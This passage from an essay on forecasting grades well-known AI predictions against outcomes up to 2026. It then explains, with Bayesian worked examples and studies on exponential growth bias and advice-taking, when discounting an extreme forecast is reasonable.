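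AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores prominent forecasts, lists this as a hit for Yudkowsky, though his 16% meant he thought it probably wouldn't happen. If his figure is taken as exactly 16%, the medal was twice as likely on his view as on Christiano's (0.16 / 0.08). A listener who had trusted them equally on this question should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. Without a medal, she should have favoured Christiano, but only by about 1.1 to one (0.92 / 0.84). The result is much stronger evidence about how fast AI learns mathematics than about whether it will kill people.

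The other dispute was over Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics, which by Todd's account came true. Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy", which suggests a probability close to zero. If he meant 1%, his log score is 4.6 (lower is better), compared with 2.3 for a more cautious sceptic who said 10%.

### Famous forecasts that missed

By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts. Only the one about the Olympiad medal was correct, and the four incorrect ones came from some of the best-known people in AI.

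In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said, "People should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. From 2014 to 2023 the number of American radiologists rose by 17%, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there is still a shortage. The Ledger tests whether AI displaced radiologists, whereas Hinton predicted that AI would read scans better and inferred that hospitals would need fewer people. That inference was his main mistake, because radiologists do more than read scans. Following his advice would have made the shortage worse.

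Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. He later said the 90% forecast had come true at Anthropic and some of its customers. But his original forecast wasn't limited to those companies, and programmers elsewhere were still writing much more than 10% of their code themselves when the six months ended.

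Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was more careful. In January 2025 he wrote that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. The Ledger marks this as a miss, which is fair for companies in general but a little harsh, since he said only "may". The change had begun in software, where Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo.

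Elon Musk wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. By the end of 2025, AI systems knew more than any person and beat most people at competition mathematics, but they still failed at long projects that ordinary professionals finish. By writing "probably", Musk gave his prediction a chance above 50%, so his forecast was clearly wrong.

Todd judges company leaders less harshly, finding them only slightly too optimistic. He reckons that someone who allowed six to 18 months for the things they promised within six would have done well. This is consistent with the Ledger's poor scores, because the Ledger counts a forecast as missed even if it comes true a few months late. But Todd's rule is easier to state now than it would have been in early 2025, and a range that runs from on time to three times as long will cover many outcomes. The rule would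 not have helped with Hinton's forecast about radiologists.

### Confident sceptics

Forecasts that AI would not do something can be as extreme as forecasts that it would. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, text-trained models were answering questions about this correctly.

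The economist Bryan Caplan, who has a long winning record in public bets, made a forecast that was easier to score. After ChatGPT got a D on one of his exams in January 2023, he bet that no AI would get As on at least five of six exams before 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same exam that March. His readers could infer little about his judgment of AI from his record of bets on politics and economics.

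A more modest forecast was that AI would not play Pokémon or a similarly difficult video game as well as a typical ten-year-old in 2026, using only general-purpose software around the model. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) judges that this forecast has already failed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after months of play, and the company's Fable model finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours.

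Other sceptical forecasts are still open. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that AI will not substantially speed up software projects by then and will still improve its author's productivity by less than 25%. The evidence so far is mixed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a METR study that found programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, though METR thought these figures were too low because the keenest AI users had avoided the study. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, the average estimate was four times as fast.

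### From abilities to effects and dangers

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their views on long-term dangers were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

That may partly reflect a weak test. Many of the scored questions were about energy or weapons, and the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, so a real but modest link would be hard to detect. Still, the result undercuts attempts by both sides to use forecasting records to settle who is right about AI risk. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median domain expert gave it 3%. Neither the superforecasters' poor Olympiad forecast nor their strong record in geopolitics shows whether 0.38% is right. A somewhat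 closer test comes in 2030, when the institute will score a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom believes that AI has reached human-level general intelligence. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts 9%.

Bold forecasters' records suggest that success in one area doesn't guarantee success in another. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that some people forecast AI's abilities well because they took steadily rising graphs seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. Nardo finds that the technical claims in Kokotajlo's 2021 story held up, but the political and cultural ones mostly did not. The China forecast in *AI 2027* fits this pattern. Nardo concludes that these forecasters will have less of an advantage because politics, the economy and culture increasingly shape what happens with AI.

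Kokotajlo's explanation of his propaganda forecast shows why the method works less well for politics than for benchmark scores. He told Collier that in 2021, large technology companies seemed to lean left and to use their moderation rules to influence public debate. He assumed that they would go further with AI's help, and that conservatives would respond by building a separate internet. Instead, this kind of moderation fell out of favor, and some of the companies came to support Donald Trump. Political trends can reverse because people object to them, while benchmark scores face no comparable pressure to fall.

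Nardo's evidence comes mainly from one man's two scenarios, but Leopold Aschenbrenner's predictions offer a similar case. In 2024 Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a long essay predicting human-level AI by 2027 and a race between the United States and China. *How did Leo do* (2026) reviews his predictions, relying largely on Claude's analysis. One reader of the review responded that Aschenbrenner had done very well for such specific predictions, except perhaps on the race with China, which was central to his argument.

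The most alarming part of *AI 2027* can't be checked yet. A reader of Second Thoughts called the scenario "really two stories", in which AI improves much as usual until early 2027 and then suddenly takes over most office work. Getting 2025 and 2026 roughly right supports the second story only if people who reject it would have expected something different by now. Some did expect much slower progress, but many people accept fast progress and doubt only the sudden change. Kokotajlo told Collier that his 2021 record should count for something, but that the new scenario involves more technological leaps, so it is harder to get right.

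In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will transform society and keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of its effects depends mainly on how fast people and organisations change. Hinton's forecast about radiologists illustrates this, because hospitals still have to fit a machine that reads scans well into the way they work. AI companies' revenue is harder to interpret. Lifland takes its rapid growth as a sign that businesses are adopting AI quickly. Second Thoughts agrees that about $60 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic together was remarkable for such a young technology, but finds it low for models as capable as their test scores suggest.

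In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He defines automated coding as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. His record is a good reason to take that date seriously, but a much weaker reason to rely on his account of what governments would do next.

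## When is it reasonable to discount an extreme forecast?

A listener is right to discount an extreme forecast when the event is rare and she can't tell a careful forecaster from one who often raises false alarms. In that case, she should also trust the forecaster less because the claim is unlikely, and even a correct forecast may not restore that trust. How much she should discount the forecast depends heavily on how likely she thought the event was before hearing it. For AI, that initial probability depends largely on whether she compares the forecast with past AI hype or with past trends in computing.

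### A worked example

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 2% chance of a banking crisis next year. This is her prior, her probability before hearing a forecast. A forecaster then says there will be one.

A sound forecaster makes this announcement 60% of the time when a crisis is coming and 1% of the time when it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives:

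(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 55%

A noisy forecaster also announces 60% of the crises that are coming, but raises a false alarm 20% of the time when nothing is coming:

(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.20) ≈ 6%

In 10,000 such years there are 200 crises, and each forecaster announces 120 of them. The sound forecaster also raises 98 false alarms, while the noisy one raises 1,960. Since both catch the same number of crises, the difference between 55% and 6% comes entirely from the false alarms.

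The listener often doesn't know whether a forecaster is sound or noisy. If she thinks the two equally likely, the announcement raises her probability of a crisis from 2% to about 10%. It also lowers her probability that the speaker is sound from 50% to about 9%, because noisy forecasters make this announcement 2,080 times in 10,000 years and sound ones only 218 times.

A listener can reasonably discount an extreme forecast without suspecting the speaker of dishonesty or a selfish motive, because the claim is improbable and most people who make such claims are prone to random error.

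But 10% is still five times her prior of 2%, and that can be enough to act on. If a crisis would cost her $100,000, her expected loss rises from $2,000 to about $10,000, so insurance that costs $5,000 becomes worth buying.

### How an unlikely claim damages its author

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models the same effect in the news media. In the model, some outlets always know the truth and others work from imperfect evidence. Consumers can't tell which is which, so they think better of an outlet whose reports fit what they already believe. This gives editors with imperfect evidence a reason to slant their reports towards their customers' beliefs, even when the evidence points the other way. The slanted reporting can leave everyone worse off, even though the consumers are reasoning correctly.

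In the banking example, staying silent counts as a report that fits what people believe. Silence raises people's estimate of the chance that a forecaster is sound from 50% to 55%, while announcing a crisis lowers it to 9%. This gives a forecaster who cares about her reputation a reason to stay silent even when she has good evidence of a crisis.

Gentzkow and Shapiro predict that news outlets slant their reports less when consumers get independent evidence of what happened. People can check a weather forecaster against the actual weather every day, but they will have to wait decades to check a forecast about 2060. Until then, they can judge the forecaster only by her reasoning, her other forecasts and how plausible she sounds.

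People do seem to judge sources this way. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (2018), Collins, Hahn and colleagues found that participants in experiments with simple messages spontaneously revised their view of a source's reliability according to how expected its claim was. The direction of this effect matches the Bayesian argument, but the result doesn't show that people discount by the right amount.

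### Why a correct call proves less than it seems

Now suppose the crisis happens. Sound and noisy forecasters both announce 60% of real crises, so a correct call doesn't help the listener tell them apart. The chance that the speaker is sound returns to 50%, where it was before she spoke.

Correctly predicting a crisis can lower the chance that a forecaster is sound. Suppose sound and noisy forecasters are equally common, and sound ones announce 60% of real crises while noisy ones announce 90%. A forecaster who predicted a real crisis then has a 40% chance of being sound (0.60 / 1.50), while one who missed it has an 80% chance (0.40 / 0.50).

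This is the central result of *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010), which derives it from a formal model of forecasting. Extreme outcomes are rare, so managers who use all the available information seldom predict them. Managers who overreact to signals predict them more often, according to *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, a summary from Fang's business school, NYU Stern.

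Some made-up numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose sales of new products follow a bell curve, and a hit is a product that sells more than two standard deviations above average, as 2.3% of products do. Two managers test products in a trial market, where the measurement error is as large as the real variation between products. The careful manager allows for this error by predicting sales halfway between the test result and the average, while the overreacting manager predicts the test result itself.

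| | Careful manager | Overreacting manager |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all products she predicts will be hits | 0.2% | 7.9% |
| Share of those predictions that prove right | 61% | 18% |
| Share of actual hits she predicted | 6% | 64% |
| Average squared error (careful manager = 1) | 1 | 2 |

The overreacting manager is the worse forecaster, but she predicts ten times as many of the actual hits. A magazine that profiled whoever predicted the most hits would almost always choose her.

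Denrell and Fang found results consistent with their model in two laboratory experiments. In the interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), Denrell says that the people who made wild bets that paid off were remembered for them, but were on average the worst predictors.

The two researchers also used the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. According to the Financial Times blog post *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (FT Alphaville, 2011), the study covered forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 by about 50 economists, who were surveyed every six months. A forecast or outcome counted as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. The economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records overall.

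One analyst correctly predicted six extreme outcomes, more than anyone else, but missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Denrell also describes the economist Sung Won Sohn, who came closest to the actual outcome in the final period by predicting high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

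A post on the investors' blog Daily Speculations objects that three years is a very short sample, with only about seven rounds of the survey. All the economists faced the same surprises in each round, so there were far fewer independent tests than forecasts. The post also argues that the result follows from the way it was measured, and reports a correlation of 0.53 between economists' scores for extreme calls and their average errors. An economist who often departs from the consensus will make more correct extreme forecasts, but also larger errors whenever the consensus is about right.

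Both objections are fair, but a listener who chooses advisers by their correct extreme forecasts will still tend to get people with larger errors, whatever causes the correlation. The study also used a mild definition of "extreme", under which a forecast of 2.4% inflation counted if the average forecast was 2%. Predicting that AI will win Olympiad gold when superforecasters think the chance is 2.3% is much more extreme.

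Denrell goes further and says that successful bold predictions don't indicate competence at all, and that even two in a row are more likely a fluke. The worked example doesn't support this as a general rule. If noisy forecasters announce 30% of real crises and sound ones announce 60%, one correct call raises the chance that the forecaster is sound to 67%, and two raise it to 80%. Noisy forecasters can catch most recessions by predicting one every year, but they can't name the year and the size of the fall that way. A correct forecast is therefore better evidence that its author is sound if it was specific.

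A much larger sample also supports discounting. The economists Halperin and Mazlish studied average survey forecasts of economic variables in 89 countries, from as early as 1989. Unusually high forecasts tended to be too high and unusually low ones too low, however far ahead the forecasters were looking. Because these were averages, the tendency isn't confined to a few eccentric forecasters.

### Experts with one big idea

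A listener can sometimes recognise a noisy forecaster by the way she thinks. *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (Tetlock, 2007) describes a study of 284 experts who made about 28,000 forecasts, mostly about world politics and economics. Tetlock, a psychologist, distinguishes two styles of thinking, which he calls hedgehog and fox. Hedgehogs confidently apply one grand theory to many subjects. Foxes draw on many ideas, distrust grand theories and change their minds more readily.

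Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives average scores from Tetlock's book, on a scale where higher is better.

| Forecaster or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models fitted to past data | 0.07 |
| Cautious extension of each case's recent trend | 0.035 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |

Hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, and worse in their own fields than outside them. In the WNYC Studios radio interview *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock explained that experts with this style of thinking use their knowledge selectively to justify increasingly extreme predictions. Hedgehogs with extreme political views were much less accurate than moderate hedgehogs, but political extremity made little difference to foxes' accuracy.

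Hedgehogs got some extreme predictions right, including civil war in Yugoslavia, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the collapse of the internet bubble. They also predicted a global depression, nuclear attacks by developing countries and a Dow Jones index of 36,000, none of which had happened when Tetlock spoke. In this respect, hedgehogs resemble the noisy forecaster in the example, who catches many real events by raising many alarms.

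The consensus is not always safer. Statistical models beat even the foxes, and some of the best methods just extended past trends. Extending a steep trend can give a forecast far outside the consensus, as it did with solar power. Tetlock's results are therefore a good reason to distrust an extreme forecast based on a grand theory, but a much weaker reason to distrust one based on a series of measurements.

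### Where the argument fails

The worked example assumed that 2% was a sensible prior. The next table keeps the same mix of sound and noisy forecasters and changes only the prior.

| Prior | Probability after the announcement | Chance that the speaker is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 9% |
| 10% | 39% | 22% |
| 30% | 71% | 37% |

If the evidence supports a starting probability of 30% but the listener starts from 2%, she ends up at 10% after hearing the forecast, when she should be at 71%. She also becomes too suspicious of the speaker and will give too little weight to that person's next warning. Someone who started from the IEA's flat solar projections would have found Greenpeace's numbers absurd and might have trusted Greenpeace less for publishing them.

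Other speakers can correct a bad prior. If a second forecaster independently makes the same announcement, the listener's probability rises from 10% to 40%, and a third raises it to 79%. But this works only if the forecasters have separate evidence; three people who have all read the same graph should count for little more than one. Many of the people who forecast rapid AI progress know each other and cite the same data, so a listener can't treat their forecasts as fully independent.

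It also makes less sense to discount a forecast because of doubts about the forecaster if she shows her reasoning. The listener couldn't see the evidence behind the announcement, so had to guess whether the forecaster was sound. But Hubbert's critics could check his figures on the oil found per foot of drilling without forming an opinion of him.

A well-reasoned forecast can also be useful when it is wrong. In 2006, the economist Nouriel Roubini argued in a speech to the International Monetary Fund that a housing collapse would spread through the financial system. According to FT Alphaville, the speech would have taught listeners something about how housing and finance were connected even if the recession had been milder than he expected. Rudolf Hauser, writing on Daily Speculations, considers someone who foresaw the 2008 crash for valid reasons but got the date wrong. An investor who followed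 that advice might have earned less for several years but avoided the crash, and a count of right and wrong forecasts would not show this.

Still, an argument can persuade people without being right. Tetlock had some experts work through various scenarios before forecasting. Overcoming Bias reports that this made the foxes less accurate, because they gave too much weight to unlikely possibilities. Vivid scenarios are therefore poor evidence by themselves. Reasoning deserves more weight if it includes steps that other people can repeat and could find to be wrong, such as a measurement or a calculation. titotal could find the errors in the *AI 2027* model because the model was public, and readers could then reject the faulty graph without deciding whether Kokotajlo was a crank.

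A long record can also make heavy discounting unreasonable, if it includes the occasions when the forecaster raised no alarm. Suppose ten similar years pass with no crisis and no prediction of one. A sound forecaster has a 90% chance of such a record (0.99¹⁰) and a noisy one has an 11% chance (0.80¹⁰), so the chance that the forecaster is sound rises from 50% to 89%. If she then predicts a crisis, the listener should put the chance of one at 29%, instead of the 10% that would be reasonable without this record. After twenty quiet years, the listener should put it at 49%, close to the 55% for a forecaster known to be sound.

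A forecaster's track record is useful only if the past questions were similar to the new one. Caplan had a winning record in bets on politics and economics, but he badly underestimated AI. Public records also tend to leave out the years when an economist gave no warning, because people rarely write articles about those years.

### Choosing the comparison

The prior usually comes from a base rate, which depends on the group of past cases the listener chooses, called the reference class. The English logician John Venn described the problem of choosing a reference class in the nineteenth century, and nobody has found a general rule that solves it.

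Someone who heard in 2022 that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025 could have compared the claim with past AI hype, such as Simon and Newell's 1957 forecasts, which were decades too early, or with past forecasts of computing trends, where Moore's and most of Kahn and Wiener's had done well.

Suppose she would get a prior of 2% from the comparison with hype and 20% from the comparison with computing. After hearing the announcement from a forecaster who may be sound or noisy, she would reach 10% in the first case and 59% in the second. She would be reasoning correctly from the evidence in both cases, and most of the difference would come from the comparison she chose before hearing the forecast.

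She also must know what the base rate counts. The 2% in the banking example is the share of years with a crisis, while the 40% for the science-fiction writers' difficult forecasts is the share of forecasts that came true, so it already reflects what those writers knew. If she starts from a figure like 40%, she shouldn't raise it just because a forecaster made the prediction, since that would count the same information twice.

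One sensible test is whether the causes at work in the old cases also apply to the new one. Simon and Newell had no measurements of how fast programs were improving, but by mid-2022 a forecaster could point to the jump in scores on the MATH benchmark. This made the Olympiad question more like a computing trend than like the 1957 forecasts, although one year's jump was weak evidence.

The test is less helpful for AI's dangers, because there is no such series to extend. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about whether AI threatens humanity. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Concerned participants compared superhuman AI to the arrival of a more capable species, and pointed out that *Homo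 sapiens* had outlasted the Neanderthals. Sceptics thought that forecasting an outcome as extraordinary as extinction would require very strong evidence. Neither group came much closer to the other's view.

Bayes' rule shows why the gap is so hard to close. In the example, an announcement from the mixed pool of forecasters would move someone who starts at 20% to 59%, but a sceptic who starts at 0.12% only to 0.7%. Even an announcement from a forecaster known to be sound would leave the sceptic below 7%.

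A listener who can't decide between reference classes can average the priors they suggest, giving more weight to the class she finds more relevant. With 80% of the weight on AI hype and 20% on computing trends, her prior for the Olympiad is 5.6%, and the announcement raises it to 25%. A sceptic about AI risk who gave just 5% weight to the concerned group's figure would move from 0.12% to about 1.1%. But anyone can invent a reference class with a high base rate, and even a small weight on it will dominate the average. The sceptic therefore needs a reason to give the species comparison 5% of the weight instead of 0.5%, and a history of failed predictions of doom is a fair argument for the lower figure.

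## Which errors of judgment make people discount too much?

People tend to project compound growth as if it were nearly a straight line, and they give too little weight to other people's estimates, especially ones far from their own. Both habits can make a sound forecast look more extreme than it is. But people also like advisers who sound sure, so some extreme forecasts do get an audience. Most of the evidence comes from students and online volunteers, and it explains only some of the errors that professional forecasters make.

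### Underestimating compound growth

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every four months. It reaches 8 after one year and 64 after two. Someone who sees it rise from 1 to 2 in the first four months, and expects the same gain in each later period, would predict only 4 after one year and 7 after two. Psychologists call this mistake exponential growth bias.

People tend to underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people exponentially rising numbers or graphs and asked them to continue the series by intuition. In some conditions, two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value.

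Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, describe a simple model that fits such answers. If the series grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as if the factor were:

α × e^(βb)

Here α is 1 or slightly more, and β is typically below 0.2. For a series that doubles at each step, e^b is 2. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, a person expects the series to grow by a factor of 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15 per step, or 15% instead of 100%. After three steps, they expect 1.5 times the last value they saw, when the true answer is 8 times. Even a straight line through the last two points would have given 2.5 times.

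Showing people more of an exponentially growing series did not help them extrapolate it. Inverting the series helped more. For example, population density can be shown as land per person instead of people per square mile, so that the numbers fall as the population grows. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people made much smaller errors with falling series, and that about a quarter extrapolated them correctly.

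The bias also shows up in household finances. If a shop lends $1,000 and asks for 12 monthly payments of $100, the annual interest rate is about 35%. It is easy to mistake it for 20%, because the payments add up to $1,200, and to overlook that the borrower owes less each month. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that households with more of this bias borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar households. In an experiment in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years.

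People could correct their errors about exponential growth by using a spreadsheet. But in a laboratory experiment, Levy and Tasoff (2017, *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*) found that people were too confident in their answers to questions about such growth and in their ability to work them out on a spreadsheet.

### What corrects the bias

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans, run in the second half of March 2020 as the coronavirus spread through the United States. In one, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

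In another study, some participants first read a three-sentence warning that cases were doubling every three days and that people often forget that the virus spreads faster each day. The warning brought their guesses closer to the true curve but removed only part of the error.

In the last study, all participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number of cases 15 days later, after five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. Some first had to write down estimates for four intermediate dates, three days apart. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of participants who estimated the final number directly. Both the warning and the intermediate steps also increased support for social distancing.

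The higher estimates were closer to the arithmetically correct answer, but that did not make them better forecasts. By early April, American cases were taking longer than three days to double. Someone who compounds correctly can still be badly wrong if they assume the growth rate will last.

How a forecaster states growth also matters. *Intuition and exponential growth* describes an experiment that gave one group a daily growth rate and another group the equivalent doubling time. Every question started from 974 cases and covered the next 30 days. Between 102 and 116 people answered each version of each question.

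| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, growth rate | Median answer, doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases if they grow 9% a day (double every 8 days) | About 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases if they grow 26% a day (double every 3 days) | About 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing the faster growth to the slower | About 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

Doubling times helped a great deal, but 67% of people who saw them still underestimated the faster growth, compared with 90% of those who saw the daily rate. The question about slowing the growth was the hardest. People who get that question wrong will also struggle to see how far apart two forecasts are when only their growth rates differ, as in many rival solar projections.

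Forecasters can also plot growth on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value and steady exponential growth becomes a straight line. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people extended curves on 20 charts. They underestimated growth most on linear scales and were more accurate on logarithmic ones. But in an experiment in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people overestimated future growth on a logarithmic chart and misread the values already on it. Charts of METR's time horizons often use a logarithmic scale, so readers could underestimate or overestimate future growth.

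### Advice far from one's own view

The weight of advice, the share of the distance that a person moves from their own estimate towards an adviser's, is easiest to see in an example. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People’s Advice*, asked students for the dates of historical events, showed them another student's answer, and let them revise. In his sample question, a student guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and the adviser says 1830. If the student changes the answer to 1885, the weight of advice is:

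(1885 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905) ≈ 0.27

That was the average weight among the 30 students in his first study. In this example, it puts the student's final answer 16 years off the correct one, 1869, whereas averaging the two estimates would have put it within two years.

The advisers were about as accurate as the students they advised, so weighting both opinions equally would have been sensible on average. Yaniv calculated that the best weights for the advice, chosen with knowledge of the answers, averaged 0.44. The students gave it less weight but still got most of the benefit just by considering it. Their average error fell from 56 years to 45 after they saw the advice, and adding 0.17 to every weight, which would have raised the average to 0.44, would have cut the remaining error by only 3% to 5%.

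Two more studies, with 48 and 76 participants, varied how far the advice was from the student's own answer. The "near" advice in the 48-person study was 24 years away on average, and the "far" advice was 94 years away. Yaniv divided the students by how accurate their first answers were.

| Group | Near | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48-person study, more knowledgeable | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
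| 48-person study, less knowledgeable | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 76-person study, more knowledgeable | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 76-person study, less knowledgeable | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The more knowledgeable students gave less weight to distant advice in both studies. This may not be a mistake, because someone who knows a subject has some reason to think that a very different answer is wrong. They could also partly tell good advice from bad. In the 76-person study, they gave distant advice a weight of 0.27 if it pointed towards the truth and 0.18 if it pointed away from it.

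Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they can recall the reasons for their own opinion but can't see the adviser's. This would also explain the difference between the groups, since people who know more can recall more reasons.

Schultze and colleagues also found that people gave little weight to advice very close to their own estimates. They argue that Yaniv missed this because he sorted advice into three broad bands. In their first experiment, 27 students estimated distances between European capitals. When the advice was closest to their own figure, they kept that figure about 80% of the time but became more confident in it. An experiment with 45 people and historical dates, designed to resemble Yaniv's, produced the same curve of weight against distance. Ren (2021) also found, in *The Effect of Distance and External Cues on Advice Taking*, that the weight did not simply fall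 with distance.

In Schultze's experiments, the further advice was from people's own estimates, the more they adjusted in absolute terms, even when the advice was two and a half times their estimate. An adviser who cared only about influence would therefore have had a reason to exaggerate. But the pattern may not hold for the larger gaps found in some real disputes. For example, the world had almost five times as much solar power in 2017 as the IEA had projected in 2010.

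Listeners often hear several forecasts at once. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky gave 170 students two, four or eight opinions on each question. They found that the students tended to ignore the opinions furthest from their own. They also found that dropping outliers can improve accuracy, but only if people drop the opinions furthest from the group's consensus instead of those furthest from their own.

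The two methods can give very different results when the listener is the outlier. Suppose she gives an event a 2% chance, and four advisers say 15%, 20%, 22% and 30%. If she drops the opinion furthest from her own, she discards the 30% and averages the rest to get 15%. If she drops the opinion furthest from the median, she discards her own 2% and the average is 22%.

### The appeal of a confident forecast

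Other experiments seem to show the opposite. Keren and Teigen (*Why Is p = .90 Better Than p = .70?*, 2001) found that lay people prefer high-probability forecasts because they are more definite. People also tend to take a high probability as a sign that the forecaster analysed the question more deeply.

This preference can reward bad forecasting. If a forecaster says 90% about events that happen 70% of the time, her average Brier score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. She would have earned a better score, 0.21, by saying 70%, and she does no better than someone who says 50% every time.

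People's reaction to uncertainty depends on how an adviser expresses it. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a numerical probability or a range of outcomes. The one exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that people disliked it when a confident-sounding adviser added "probably".

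In later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that adding a confidence interval to an estimate generally made people more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation was fairly certain.

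An extreme probability is also different from an extreme outcome. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen) found that people making their own predictions from a frequency distribution favoured values near the middle and overestimated how likely those values were. A forecast that gives 95% to a middling result should therefore please most audiences. If the 95% is for an extreme result instead, the confidence should still appeal to them, but the outcome should put them off.

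How people treat a forecast also depends a lot on whether they already have an opinion. Yaniv's participants had just typed in their own answers, so they had something to defend, while someone choosing between two weather forecasters usually doesn't. In one of his studies, less knowledgeable students gave advice far from their own answers a weight of 0.49, almost three times the weight that more knowledgeable students gave it. A confident prediction about AI might impress newcomers but put off people who have already settled on a date of their own. This is a guess from separate experiments, none of which varied confidence and distance together.

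### From the laboratory to professional forecasts

Professional forecasters can calculate compound growth on a computer, and several of their errors don't look like exponential growth bias. Many people in AI Digest's survey expected AI revenue to grow fast but chose too low a rate, and LEAP's panel started its time-horizon forecasts from an outdated figure. The flat solar projections look much more like the bias, though a model produced them.

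The advice experiments also leave out most of what happens in a real dispute. Yaniv's students saw only a stranger's number, without the reasons behind it. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, forecasters and experts heard each other's reasons at length and still hardly changed their forecasts, so not knowing the other side's reasons can't fully explain why people discount its forecasts.

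In his own forecasts, Todd often split the difference between the slower and faster trends in AI progress. For example, a time horizon of one hour would grow in two years to about 11 hours if it doubled every seven months, and to 64 hours if it doubled every four months. Splitting the difference in the number of doublings gives about 26 hours.

That was a defensible compromise in early 2025, but neither trend leads to 26 hours. A forecaster who thinks both trends are plausible should give a range that comfortably includes 11 and 64 hours, because a single middle figure hides how far apart they are. Todd adds that he gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would speed up further.

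His other mistake was to read benchmark scores on a linear scale, which can matter a lot. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 2% at the start of 2025 to 40% at the end. Adding points at the same pace gives about 69% by the end of September 2026. A better method is to multiply the odds of solving a problem, because repeatedly doubling the score would soon take it past 100%. The odds rose about 33-fold in 2025, from 1:49 to 2:3, and the same pace gives a score of 90% by the end of September 2026. The actual score that month was 94%.

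Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts improved afterwards. The FrontierMath calculation is easier to make now than it was in January 2026, because it extends a single year's change and the result now shows which scale to prefer. A forecaster at the time would have had to justify the choice of scale from how scores had risen on older benchmarks.

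## What does an extreme forecast cost the person who makes it?

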